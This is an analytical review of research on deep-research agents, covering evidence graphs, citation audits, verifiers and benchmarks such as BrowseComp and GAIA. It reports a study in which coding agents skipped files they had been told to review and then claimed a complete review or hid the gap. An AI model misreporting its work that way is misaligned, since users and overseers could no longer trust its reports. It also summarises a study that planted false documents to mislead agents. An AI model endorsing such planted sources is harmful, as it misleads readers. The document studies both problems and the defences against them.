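The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | Type of question | Searcher alone | Argus, one Searcher | Argus, eight Searchers |
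|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Single facts that are hard to find | 55.0 | 62.2 | 74.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | The same in Chinese | 62.3 | 74.4 | 83.4 |
| GAIA | Everyday tasks that need several tools | 84.5 | 88.0 | 93.2 |
| SEAL-0 | Questions that defeat a single search | 48.9 | 53.2 | 56.2 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | Search tasks written by Chinese professionals | 62.0 | 67.0 | 73.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 43.2 | 44.2 | 49.8 |
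| FrontierScience Olympiad | Science competition problems | 72.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| FrontierScience Research | Open-ended research problems | 5.4 | 13.2 | 25.0 |

Argus outscores the Searcher alone by an average of 5.5 points with one initial Searcher and 12.7 points with eight. Without the Navigator, running more Searchers helps little. On BrowseComp, a majority vote among eight Searchers beat a single Searcher by only 1.2 points. The Navigator added 7.2 points when it started with one Searcher and 19.5 when it started with eight.

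Zhang and colleagues tested how much the graph contributes by giving the Navigator the same evidence in three forms for its final answer. On BrowseComp, it scored 74.5% with the full graph, 72.0% without the support and contradiction labels or most of the notes on each claim, and 69.3% with plain text and no arrows. Even with plain text, the Navigator beat a single Searcher by 14 points, so most of the gain came from the evidence it had gathered, though the graph had helped direct the searches for that evidence.

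With 64 Searchers, Argus scored 86.2% on BrowseComp, compared with 85.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best commercial model in the comparison. The 0.3-point gap is too small to mean much, since the standard deviation between runs of Argus is up to 0.73 points. It is also unclear how much verification took place in this test, because Zhang and colleagues describe 64 as both the number of initial Searchers and the limit on all Searchers, which would leave none for follow-up queries.

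The 64 Searchers used 25.6 million tokens per question, far more than a model can read at once. The Navigator answered from a 21,500-token view of the graph, about 1/1,200 of that total.

### Is the output "fully auditable"?

Zhang and colleagues base this description on the graph's structure. Every factual claim in the answer links back to evidence nodes and their web addresses, so Argus should score well on a measure like provenance coverage. Unlike ordinary footnotes, the graph can also show an auditor which claims the evidence contradicts.

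But an audit also depends on whether the arrows are right, and the same model selects the evidence, draws the arrows, labels the claims and writes the answer. If the Navigator wrongly treats "up to 18%" as support for "18%", the graph will still show the claim as supported.

The paper doesn't report how often the arrows are correct, and all eight benchmarks score the final answer. The test with the three forms of evidence suggests indirectly that most of the labels and notes are right, because they probably wouldn't have raised the score otherwise. The error rate could be measured, as Sang and colleagues did for search logs by comparing their software's arrows with hand-drawn ones.

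Argus may also overcount corroborating sources. It merges evidence from the same web address, so one page can't count twice in favour of a claim. But a trade magazine and a local newspaper that both repeat the sensor manufacturer's press release have different addresses, so Argus could count them as independent sources.

The compression may also lose details that an auditor needs. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* measured this kind of loss in NVIDIA's AI-Q by checking what each agent wrote against what it had received. It found mistakes in 3.8% of extracts from single pages, 62.0% of sentences in summaries of several pages, and 70.8% of sentences in researchers' notes. These mistakes include missing citations as well as unsupported statements, and the automatic judge agreed with human annotators on only 76% of a sample. Still, the gap between extracts and summaries is very large. Argus's page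 summaries resemble the extracts, but the Navigator also condenses findings from many pages, which is where AI-Q's agents made most of their mistakes.

Other systems keep more of the original evidence. *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) stores a word-for-word quotation and its web address with each finding, and no model rewrites these records before the writing stage.

For data analysis, software can draw some of the arrows itself. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automatically traces which variables went into each calculation. The model still has to describe in words what a calculated number means, and the description can be misleading. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their check "enforces provenance, not semantic truth". In their evaluation, the recorded evidence supported 87.6% of the claims in the system's answers, compared with 78.5% for the best other system.

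### EviGraph: checking the graph before writing

*EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that run experiments and write papers. Its graph links a research problem to a gap in earlier work, a hypothesis, an experiment, a finding and a claim. A model inspects the links, and if it finds a weak node, the system redoes that node and everything that depends on it. If the repair makes the graph worse, the system restores an earlier version.

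In one run, the experiment finished without errors, but the inspector flagged the hypothesis as unrelated to the gap that supposedly motivated it. The system then replaced the hypothesis and redid the experiment, finding and claim.

EviGraph starts writing only when every claim it has kept has a complete chain of evidence. But only 37.9% of the claims in its finished papers had traceable support, compared with 27% for AutoResearchClaw and 14.4% for NanoResearch, two rival systems. Ren and colleagues consider this measure conservative because the model that extracts claims from the papers also picks up broad and implicit statements. The writing model may also have added claims that were never in the graph. Whatever the cause, checking the graph doesn't guarantee that the finished paper matches it.

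NanoResearch had the lowest share of supported claims but the most accurate numbers. Of the experimental values in its papers, 96.2% matched its records, compared with 87.7% for EviGraph. An agent can evidently copy its results correctly and still draw conclusions they don't support.

### HiEviDR-Bench: testing agents against known links

Researchers can also start with a graph that people have checked and test whether agents find the evidence in it. For *HiEviDR-Bench*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft questions and evidence graphs from Wikipedia and recent research papers. Automatic filters cut 30,000 drafts to 3,407, and the researchers selected 2,000 after human validation. In their final verdicts, the annotators judged 99.8% of the links from evidence to claims correct.

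Each report receives five scores out of 20, for overall quality, evidence traceability, citations, claims and the final answer. The traceability score is:

20 × (2a + b + c) ÷ 4

Here a is the share of the key evidence that the agent found, b is the share it cited, and c is the share of irrelevant evidence it left out of the report. If an agent finds six of ten key items, cites four of them and leaves out 80% of the irrelevant evidence, it scores 20 × (1.2 + 0.4 + 0.8) ÷ 4 = 12.

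Sun and colleagues tested 16 models, both with a single search and with a deep-research procedure of up to three rounds. The models' average scores were 17.5 to 19.8 for report quality but only 5.1 to 9.9 for traceability and below 3 for answers. Models with similar scores for report quality could still differ widely on citations and answers. On the Wikipedia questions in deep-research mode, the small Qwen3.5-4B scored 19.1 for report quality and Grok-4.5 scored 19.0, but Grok-4.5 did much better on citations (9.2 against 6.7) and answers (2.9 against 1.6).

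A report gets no marks for its answer unless it has first supported every required claim, and only 3.8 to 11.5% of reports did. An agent that reached the right answer through other good evidence could score zero, so the very low answer scores don't mean that nearly all the answers were wrong. Sun and colleagues also ran the models in their own research software, not in commercial products.

### When the trail leads to a false source

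An answer can be false even if every arrow in the graph is correct, because a source can be false. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested how agents react to convincing documents that support a false conclusion. They took 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, set a false conclusion for each, and confirmed by hand that authoritative sources ruled it out. They generated 5,933 documents supporting these conclusions and added them to the search results of isolated test systems, without publishing anything on the web.

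The study tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. A report counted as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. An LLM judge made this decision and agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300 reports.

No report reached the false conclusions without the false documents, but an average of 54.7% did when a single false document was available. Adding more made little difference, and the average peaked at 61.0% with three. These figures measure how agents respond to false documents, not how often agents encounter them in normal use.

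Timing had a much larger effect. The average was 40.5% when the documents appeared in the first search, but 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that saw the documents early still had searches left that might turn up contrary evidence. Documents that looked like scientific papers or came from seemingly prestigious institutions also misled the agents more often than informal posts or documents from obscure publishers.

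Gemini Deep Research endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. Zhu and colleagues couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the documents as local sources. Gemini may have given these more weight than pages it found itself, since users normally choose such files for a reason.

Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had all classified as misleading. The five included the three models that ran the open-source agents. During research tasks, the same models often accepted the conclusions of documents they had rejected when asked to check them.

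Argus's verification step might help here because the Navigator looks for independent support when it labels a claim unverified. But several false documents at different addresses could look like independent confirmation. Zhu and colleagues didn't test Argus, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test it with planted documents.

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow: an instruction to treat information as unverified until reliable sources confirmed it, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim.

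| Defence | Reports endorsing the false conclusion (range across three models) |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
| Second agent | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

The combination worked best for two of the three models, but for Intern-S1-Pro it did worse than either defence alone. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the false documents again and treat them as confirmation.

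## ClaimWriter: writing the report from sourced facts

EviGraph checked every claim in its graph before writing, yet most claims in its finished papers had no traceable support. An agent can evidently lose the links to its evidence at the last step, when a model turns notes into prose. Wu's August 2026 paper redesigns that step with ClaimWriter, which writes reports from facts that are still linked to their sources. The paper also introduces ClaimProbe, an audit of finished reports.

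### ClaimProbe's four measures

ClaimProbe splits a report into single claims and compares them with the evidence the agent retrieved. It measures hallucination, misattribution, "citation hygiene" and necessary-fact recall. Citation hygiene presumably covers faults in the citations themselves, such as missing or malformed ones. Necessary-fact recall is the share of essential facts in the evidence that the report includes.

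Recall reveals omissions, which citation audits can't detect. Suppose the leak-sensor report describes the utility's pilot accurately, including "up to 18%" and the manufacturer's role, but leaves out the university trial that found an average reduction of 9%. Every sentence would pass a citation check, but the council would see only the best case.

The score depends on which facts the auditor considers necessary, and two experts could easily draw up different lists. It also depends on the search, because an audit against retrieved evidence can't penalise a report for omitting a study the agent never found. That is fair when the aim is to test the writer, but it could make an agent with a poor search tool look thorough.

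The hallucination measure also depends on the search, since it can count true statements that the model remembered from training.

### How a rubric score can hide a bad claim

Using ClaimProbe, Wu found that strong research systems can omit key evidence and misattribute claims while their rubric scores stay the same. Sun and colleagues found a similar gap between report quality and traceability on HiEviDR-Bench.

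This is partly because a judge that reads only the report can check whether it covers costs, compares alternatives and has citations, but can't detect that the article cited for the 18% figure is about leaks in customers' own pipes.

Checking sources helps, but it may change the total score only slightly. *CompareDR* (2026) describes a benchmark that scores research reports individually and against each other, then uses source checks to revise the scores. In a report on removing alcohol from wine, the check found a claim that didn't match its source, and the score for evidence fell from 4 to 3. If evidence were one of 20 equally weighted criteria, the report's average would fall by only 0.05 points. A wrong claim about the main question could lower the average by no more than one about a side issue.

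The checks were not always right either. The check on the wine report gave an incomplete summary of what the source said about recovering aromas. Others lowered a score because the checker couldn't open a source, which isn't evidence against the claim. Another check raised the evidence score from 4 to 5 after official documentation confirmed a technical explanation.

Ding and colleagues make the related criticism that the measures used for AI-written literature surveys reward a text for resembling a survey. They worry most about a confident synthesis that combines several papers into a claim that none of them makes. Each paper is real and relevant, so a judge without the papers would probably think the paragraph was well supported.

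Uncited claims can also go unchecked. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark with 50 report-writing tasks, criticises earlier tests for checking only some of the explicitly cited statements. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) addresses this by calculating two rates. Citation faithfulness is the percentage of linked claims that are supported, and claim groundedness is the percentage of all claims that are supported. If a report makes 40 claims and cites sources for 20, and those sources support 18, its faithfulness is 90% and its groundedness is 45%.

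A stable total rubric score doesn't show that a report's facts are correct. Rubrics can still measure whether the report is clear and answers the question, and their designers can add criteria for accuracy.

### From source facts to a draft

ClaimWriter extracts facts from the sources, maps them to an outline based on the user's question, and then drafts each section from claims linked to those sources. An ordinary writing agent might instead start from a researcher's summary and leave another agent to find citations afterwards.

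For the leak sensors, the extracted facts might look like this. The example is invented, including the price.

| Fact | Source | Content | Section of the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Utility's web page, 2023 | Sensors cut leakage by up to 18% in a six-month pilot in four older districts, according to preliminary figures from the manufacturer | How much leakage do sensors prevent? |
| F2 | University trial | Sensors cut leakage by 9% on average | How much leakage do sensors prevent? |
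| F3 | Supplier's price list | Each sensor costs $400 | What would they cost? |

The writer could then draft the first section from F1 and F2: "The manufacturer reported a reduction of up to 18% in one utility's older districts, while a university trial found an average of 9%." Each half of the sentence already has its source, so no agent has to look for a page that resembles the claim.

The links can't prevent every error. The extracting model could still shorten "up to 18%" to "18%", and every later stage would repeat the mistake while linking to the right source. The drafting model could also add a claim or strengthen one.

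*Provenance Before Prose* (2026) describes a stricter design for statistical reports. Its software creates a claim only if each required field points to recorded evidence. The claim's record includes its numbers, the direction of any effect and how strongly the writer may word it. A separate component inspects the claims without changing them, and another turns its findings into limits on the writing. For example, a limit could prevent the writer from calling a correlation a cause. Such rules are probably easier to apply to a table of statistical results than to web pages, where a model first has to work out what was measured.

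### When a source changes

Suppose the utility corrects its figure from 18% to 11%. In a system like ClaimWriter, F1 would be linked to the section on leakage, so the model could redraft that section and leave the one on costs alone. Without such links, the agent would have to rewrite the whole report or search it for the old figure.

Replacing the number wouldn't always be enough. If the draft had noted that the manufacturer's figure was twice the university's, that comparison would now be wrong, even though it doesn't mention 18%. An estimate of how soon the sensors pay for themselves might also depend on the old figure, in a section that doesn't cite the utility. The system can update these sentences only if it has recorded that they depend on F1.

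An automatic update also needs to distinguish between a source correcting an old figure and publishing a new one. A 2026 pilot with a reduction of 11% would not make the 2023 figure wrong. The auditors in *AgenticFinBench* keep each claim's stated period and refute the claim only with evidence from the same period. Without a similar rule, an automatic update could replace a correct historical figure.

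In Wu's comparison of ways to update a report, ClaimWriter carried the changed facts into the revised report at the highest rate and was more cost-effective. This is useful because *Beyond Single-shot Writing* found deep-research agents unreliable at revising reports over several turns. But the method with the highest rate can still leave old facts in place, and a reader who relies on an updated report needs to know how many.

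### Replacing one part of three systems

Wu tested ClaimWriter in three existing deep-research frameworks, replacing only the part that writes the report. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, recall of necessary facts rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, and overall report quality stayed largely the same.

If a hypothetical system had unsupported material in 18% of its claims, these factors would lower that share to between 4% and 7%. If it included half of the necessary facts, they would raise that share to between 60% and 85%. The starting point matters a great deal to a user. A fall from 40% to 10% is the same relative improvement as a fall from 4% to 1%, but a system at 10% would still be unsafe to rely on without checking.

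This is stronger evidence than a comparison between two complete systems, which can differ in their models, search tools, planning and number of searches. Any of these could account for a better report. When only the writer changes, the difference should come from the writer. Getting the same result in three frameworks also makes it less likely that ClaimWriter just happened to suit one of them.

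If the search stayed the same, the rise in recall means that the original writers left out facts that had already been retrieved. Developers who add searches to fix missing facts may therefore be working on the wrong part of the system.

But the swap changes the whole writer at once, so the benefit could come from extracting the facts, assigning them to sections or drafting with the links in view. A developer who wanted only the cheapest useful part would need tests that remove these steps one at a time.

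A bigger concern is that Wu designed both ClaimWriter and ClaimProbe, the audit that scored it. Because ClaimWriter builds reports from claims, its sentences may be easier for ClaimProbe to split into claims and match to sources. This could improve the scores even if a careful reader found no fewer errors. A test with someone else's audit, or with people checking a sample without knowing which writer produced it, would help rule this out. Automated checkers also make mistakes, as *DeepFact* shows.

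If the overall quality result comes from rubric scores, it shows that ClaimWriter's reports remain readable and complete enough to satisfy a judge. But it is weak evidence that ClaimWriter introduced no other problems, because Wu's audit shows that such scores can miss important omissions.

### DeepSurvey and XCIENTIST: claims about earlier work

Four other designs keep facts linked to sources, but they start doing so earlier in the research. DeepSurvey, which writes literature surveys, extracts structured notes from the full text of papers. *DeepSurvey* (2026) criticises existing systems for matching citations to text that is already written instead of deriving the text from the cited evidence. The system also searches the papers' official code repositories for technical details the papers omit, and verifies the survey in a loop.

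In one test, a coding agent given a survey from DeepSurvey beat the best published result on PINNacle, a benchmark for neural networks that solve differential equations. The survey was evidently useful, but the test didn't measure how accurate its citations were. A coding agent tests its ideas by running them, so it can recover from a misreported paper in a way that most human readers can't.

XCIENTIST reviews the literature as well as running experiments and writing them up. It stores passages from papers in an evidence graph and consults them again when it plans experiments. Wang and colleagues, who built it, audited its claims and those of three other systems. The part of the audit most relevant to a cited report covers claims about earlier work. A claim fails if, for example, it presents a result found under restricted conditions as support for a broader idea. Describing a pilot in four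 older districts as evidence about a whole water network would be the same mistake.

Adding up the counts for the three research tasks gives the following results:

| System | Claims about earlier work | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 103 | 1 | 12 |
| Three other systems combined | 59 | 6 | 34 |

XCIENTIST's mismatch rate was about 1%, compared with 10% for the others, but six mismatches are too few for a precise comparison. Each system also made its own claims, some of which may have been harder to support. Because the audit compared complete systems, it can't separate the effect of XCIENTIST's evidence graph from that of its other parts, such as its checks on experiments. Wu's swap avoids this problem.

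### VeriTrace: sorting findings before storing them

Zhao and colleagues' VeriTrace organises its research as a graph of concepts, each with a list of what the agent still needs to find out. Before a search, the planner writes down the expected results. A reader model then extracts findings from each page and gives the page separate ratings from 1 to 5 for relevance and credibility.

Next, the program that manages the graph sorts the findings into four kinds:

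- **Satisfying:** the finding provides something the planner asked for. The utility's 18% figure would satisfy a request for a measured reduction.
- **Redundant:** the graph already has it, so the program doesn't add it again. A newspaper article repeating the 18% figure would fall into this group.
- **Contradictory:** the program records the conflict and keeps the earlier evidence. The university's 9% might count as one.
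- **Unexpected:** the finding is relevant to the user's question but matches none of the planner's expectations. It may lead the agent to reorganise its research.

If a page is relevant but not credible, the planner looks for a more authoritative source. The manufacturer's preliminary figures should lead to such a search.

This sorting compares a finding with the rest of the graph but doesn't test whether the page supports the finding. If the reader model turned "up to 18%" into "18%", the manager could still file the finding as satisfying. As a safeguard, VeriTrace stores the word-for-word quotation alongside the finding, so the writer or an auditor could notice the difference.

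Zhao and colleagues removed VeriTrace's main mechanisms one at a time. Without the sorting step, the agent stopped when its store looked full, even if it hadn't resolved the concepts, and ran fewer follow-up searches. Without feedback on how far a search had fallen short of expectations, it searched more, but quality didn't rise in proportion. When it couldn't reorganise the graph, it did noticeably worse on harder questions.

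On DeepResearch Bench, the complete VeriTrace system beat the strongest rival running the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, by an average of 4.82 percentage points for insight and 1.83 points overall. These scores measure report quality, and Wu found that such scores can stay stable even when the facts are wrong. They support the claim that VeriTrace does better research, but they don't show that it makes fewer unsupported statements.

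### PANINI-DR: no finding without evidence

*PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each finding against its source before other agents can use it. The paper's example question is how old the US president's wife was when Egypt and Israel signed the Camp David Accords.

A planning agent breaks this down into blanks for the date of the signing, the president, his wife and her date of birth, and records which blanks depend on others. Researcher agents then propose answers with citations, and ordinary code checks that each answer has the right type, such as a date, and has evidence attached. A separate Verifier agent decides whether the cited text supports the answer and whether it rules out plausible alternatives. The system fills the blank only if both verdicts are positive.

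If a researcher proposed Ronald Reagan, the Verifier should reject him because he wasn't in office on the date of the signing. Otherwise, the system could find Nancy Reagan's correct date of birth, calculate her age correctly and still give the wrong answer. With Jimmy Carter in the blank, the next search finds that Rosalynn Carter was born on 18 August 1927, and ordinary code calculates that she was 51 at the signing on 17 September 1978.

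Turali and colleagues tested PANINI-DR and seven other systems on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, and on FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several sources. All the systems used the same model, gpt-oss-120b. The researchers counted each system's correct answers, then counted only those that software could recover from the evidence the system had saved. The table shows four of the eight systems.

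| System | BrowseComp-Plus: correct | BrowseComp-Plus: correct and recoverable | FRAMES: correct | FRAMES: correct and recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANINI-DR | 73.3% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 66.1% |
| SLEUTH | 57.3% | 54.0% | 77.2% | 55.2% |
| HyMem | 48.7% | 46.7% | 70.8% | 36.7% |
| Re-TRAC | 39.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 46.1% |

On FRAMES, PANINI-DR led SLEUTH by only two points on correct answers but by 11 points on recoverable ones. HyMem's score fell by almost half when only recoverable answers counted. It may have answered some questions from the model's memory, or it may have read the right pages but saved too little of them. The recoverable count relies on matching text, so it can include answers that the matching passage doesn't support. In a separate audit, a language model checked for that support, and PANINI-DR stayed ahead of SLEUTH.

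The researchers also tested parts of the system separately. Adding the structured plan and the stored findings raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 41.3% to 58.0%. In another test, the full set of verification checks added 16 points to both accuracy and recoverable answers. That test removed the Verifier along with the checks for citations and attached evidence, so it doesn't show what the rule about evidence achieves alone. A rejection also triggers another attempt, so some of the gain may come from the extra searching.

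The rejections usually led to real changes. Of 101 proposals that the Verifier accepted after an earlier rejection, 77 had a different answer or different sources. The other 24 passed with the same answer and sources, which suggests that some of the Verifier's decisions are unstable.

PANINI-DR also used an estimated 7.3 times as much computation as SLEUTH. However, its checks improved accuracy more than repeated runs of SLEUTH did. Running SLEUTH eight times on each question and taking its most common answer used slightly more computation than PANINI-DR but reached only 64.7% on BrowseComp-Plus.

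These tests all require short answers, which leave a model little room to drop a qualifier or overstate a finding. A writer turning the same verified findings into a long report would have more room to make these errors.

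## DeepVerifier: an agent that checks its own answer

Unlike PANINI-DR, which checks each finding as soon as a researcher agent proposes it, DeepVerifier starts once the agent has an answer. It looks for weak points in how the agent reached that answer and investigates them. Wan, Fang and colleagues, from Tencent and several universities, introduced DeepVerifier in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (January 2026). In their tests, the verifier ran on the same model as the agent it was checking.

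### Why checking can be easier than answering

The design relies on what the AI researcher Jason Wei calls the asymmetry of verification. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei points out that a sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Similarly, an agent may have to browse hundreds of websites to answer a BrowseComp question, but once it has a candidate answer, it can search directly to check whether that candidate meets the question's conditions.

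Not every task is easier to check than to do. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum, and Wei notes that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. A research report is much more like an essay than a sudoku in this respect.

Even a short answer can be hard to check. Wan and colleagues mention an agent that relies on an incomplete secondary source to find a researcher's earliest publication. A checker can quickly confirm that the paper the agent names exists, but confirming that there is no earlier one could take as long as the original search.

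### A taxonomy of 555 errors

To find out where a verifier should look, Wan and colleagues first studied how agents fail. They ran Cognitive Kernel-Pro, an open-source research agent, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 90 web research tasks. It failed about half of them. Two annotators independently compared each failed run with a human's solution and listed the agent's mistakes. On average, 63% of one annotator's mistakes also appeared on the other's list. The merged list had 555 errors, or roughly 12 per failed run, which the researchers sorted into five classes and 13 subclasses:

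- **Finding sources:** the agent consults the wrong evidence or relies on generic searches. This was the most common class.
- **Reasoning:** it draws a conclusion too early, misreads a source or makes something up.
- **Understanding the problem:** it misinterprets the task or drifts away from it.
- **Actions:** it uses the wrong tool or formats a command incorrectly.
- **Step limit:** it runs out of steps, often because of an earlier mistake.

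The annotators could see where a run went wrong because they could compare it with the human's solution. DeepVerifier doesn't have that solution, so it can use the taxonomy only to flag behaviour that looks risky.

### From a finished answer to a score

Suppose a user asks who measured the 18% cut in leakage in the utility's pilot, and the agent answers that the utility did. DeepVerifier would handle this invented example as follows:

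1. **Summarise the trace.** The full trace is far too long for a model to read at once, so DeepVerifier lists the sources the agent visited at each step and what it learned from them. Here the agent read about the pilot in a trade magazine.
2. **Match behaviour to the taxonomy.** The agent never opened the utility's own page, so DeepVerifier flags its reliance on a secondary source.
3. **Ask follow-up questions.** DeepVerifier writes at most three yes-or-no questions and names a source for each. One might be whether the utility's page says that the utility took the measurements itself.
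4. **Search for answers.** A research agent receives only the source and the question. It opens the page, finds "preliminary figures from the manufacturer" and answers no.
5. **Score the original answer.** A judge reads the summary and the new findings, then gives a score from 1 (completely incorrect) to 4 (completely correct). A score of 1 or 2 is a rejection.
6. **Retry with feedback.** After a rejection, DeepVerifier writes up to three instructions for another attempt, and can include the right answer if it has already turned up. The loop ends when the judge accepts an answer or the agent reaches the retry limit.

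The agent in step 4 doesn't receive the original answer or the reasoning behind it, so neither can influence the agent. But the same model chose the question and the source. If the summary in step 1 omits an important detail, the question probably won't cover it.

### What the verifier caught

Wan and colleagues tested DeepVerifier on answers to the GAIA questions that require web browsing. They also tested a reduced version without follow-up search, in which the judge received only the original run, and another that could search but had no targeted questions to guide it.

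The paper gives its results as percentages, without counts. The percentages fit a set of 90 answers, 42 of them wrong, and all the counts in this table are derived from that fit. The paper reports that DeepVerifier caught 71.43% of the wrong answers (30/42), that 75% of its rejections were justified (30/40), and that 75.56% of all its verdicts were right (68/90).

| Version | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers missed | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers among those accepted |
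|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepVerifier | 30 | 12 | 10 | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| Without follow-up search | 6 | 36 | 0 | 36 of 84 (43%) |
| Without targeted questions | 20 | 22 | 3 | 22 of 67 (33%) |

Without any check, 47% of the answers were wrong. Among the answers DeepVerifier accepted, 24% were wrong, but it also rejected about one in five correct answers.

The version without search caught only obvious problems, such as a run that failed to execute properly. The version without targeted questions tended to redo the whole task and could repeat the original agent's mistakes. Adding the questions caught ten more wrong answers but rejected seven more right ones, so the number of correct verdicts rose only from 65 to 68. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

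Wan and colleagues summarise these results as an improvement of 12 to 48% in F1, but the differences are in percentage points. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of rejections that were justified, and it does not count right answers that were accepted.

### Gains over ten rounds of feedback

In a separate experiment, the agent used DeepVerifier's feedback to try again, for up to ten rounds.

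| Test | Model | Without feedback | Best round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, all questions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.2% | 60.1% | 58.9% |
| GAIA, web questions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.1% | 63.3% | 62.2% |
| GAIA, all questions | GPT-4.1 | 29.5% | 32.5% | 31.9% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 47% | 44% |
| BrowseComp | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 10% | 9% |

With Claude, accuracy on GAIA peaked around the fourth round, up about 8 points overall and 12 on the web questions (11 more right answers out of 90). GPT-4.1 gained only 3 points on the full set.

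More rounds don't keep helping because a retry can also spoil a right answer. Let f be the share of rejected wrong answers that a retry fixes, and b the share of rejected right answers that it spoils. With the counts from the verification test, one round would change the number of right answers by:

30f − 10b

The round helps unless retries spoil right answers at more than three times the rate they fix wrong ones. In later rounds, the easy errors are gone and f falls. But if the verifier keeps rejecting a right answer, each retry may replace it with a wrong one. Wan and colleagues observed that fixes were more common at first but declined quickly, while right answers kept turning into wrong ones at a lower, steadier rate. Wrong answers that the verifier accepts also stay wrong, because acceptance ends the loop.

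*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share of all answers that are right. This estimates the most a system could gain by generating new answers until the verifier accepts one. For DeepVerifier, the derived counts give 76% − 53%, or about 23 points, compared with 14 without targeted questions and 4 without search. The agent's actual gain on the web questions was at most 12 points. The formula assumes that the agent will eventually produce a right answer, but an agent that can't find the necessary page may fail every time.

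Training can also improve an agent's use of feedback. Wan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary research runs plus 4,646 examples taken from successful verifications. The model gained 5.5 points on GAIA after ten rounds, compared with 2.6 for a version trained without the verification examples.

### Newer models and longer reports

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 are both from early 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then. Claude started at 5% on BrowseComp in this experiment, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.9% in the comparison with Argus. With a better agent, the verifier has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject by mistake. If an agent answered 90 of 100 questions correctly and DeepVerifier kept the same error rates, it would catch seven of the ten wrong answers but reject 19 right ones. A verifier running on a current model should do better,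 but these results don't show how much better.

In a newer study, *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined ten agents that carry out tasks on a computer's command line. The researchers replayed each run up to the agent's first complete solution, tested that solution with the official grader, and compared the result with the agent's own check. The agents checked their work in 99.5% of runs but detected only 61% of the wrong solutions. When they reported an error, they were right 93% of the time, but they repaired only 49% of the errors they had correctly detected.

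Only 52% of the solutions that passed the agents' own checks were right, partly because the averages imply that only about a third of the first solutions were right. The agents still gained an average of 25 points between their first and final solutions. But they could often run a test to see whether something worked, which is rarely possible for a claim in a research report.

DeepVerifier's three yes-or-no questions may be enough to check one short answer, but they can't cover a report with a hundred claims. Wan and colleagues expect their approach to extend "naturally" to reports but tested only short answers. Ding and colleagues warn that success on questions with one verifiable answer doesn't carry over to long reports. A developer could run DeepVerifier on each claim separately, but this would take far more computation and still wouldn't identify what the report had left out.

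### Does the checker repeat the writer's errors?

Rasheed and colleagues object to reviewers that share the writer's evidence, and their objection also applies to self-checking. A checker that uses the same model as the writer may also have the same blind spots.

In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested how many errors a check catches when it uses the same evidence as the answer. They gave a small model, Mistral-7B, 60 questions about company filings and changed one figure in each passage it read, for example by multiplying the figure by 1.18. A check against the altered passage caught 35% of the resulting errors, presumably cases where the model wrote a number that wasn't in the passage. A check against the original passage caught 77%. With DeepSeek-R1-8B on 40 questions, the rates were 68% and 90%.

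The higher figures are upper limits, because the researchers supplied the correct passage, which a working verifier would have to find. DeepVerifier's results suggest that searching is worthwhile. The judge caught six errors when it had only the original run, and 30 when it also had the answers to targeted follow-up searches. All three versions used the same model, so sharing a model didn't prevent the checker from finding most of the errors. The test doesn't show whether a different model would have found more.

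Lu and colleagues compared 37 open models, mostly on mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. Models gained the least from checking their own answers and the most from a checker in another model family. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or closely related models. One possible reason is that newer models already check their work while answering, which leaves less for a second check to find. Qwen3 models checked their work this way in 96% of their outputs. The checkers had no web search, so the results apply more to a model rereading an answer than to one looking for new evidence.

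Plausible errors are harder to catch than explicit ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of plausible wrong values. In another test, coding agents skipped files they had been told to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. The paper recommends that an agent state what it checked and where, separately from how confident it is. DeepVerifier's list of questions, sources and answers already provides most of this information.

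### Why repeated votes add little

Running a verifier several times and taking a majority vote may not make it more reliable, because a model that misunderstands a passage once will probably misunderstand it again. In the FinVeriQA experiment, changing the figure reduced the accuracy of Mistral's majority answer from 50% to zero. Agreement among its five attempts stayed between 55 and 59%, so the change could not be detected from the level of agreement.

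Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel is really worth:

Effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

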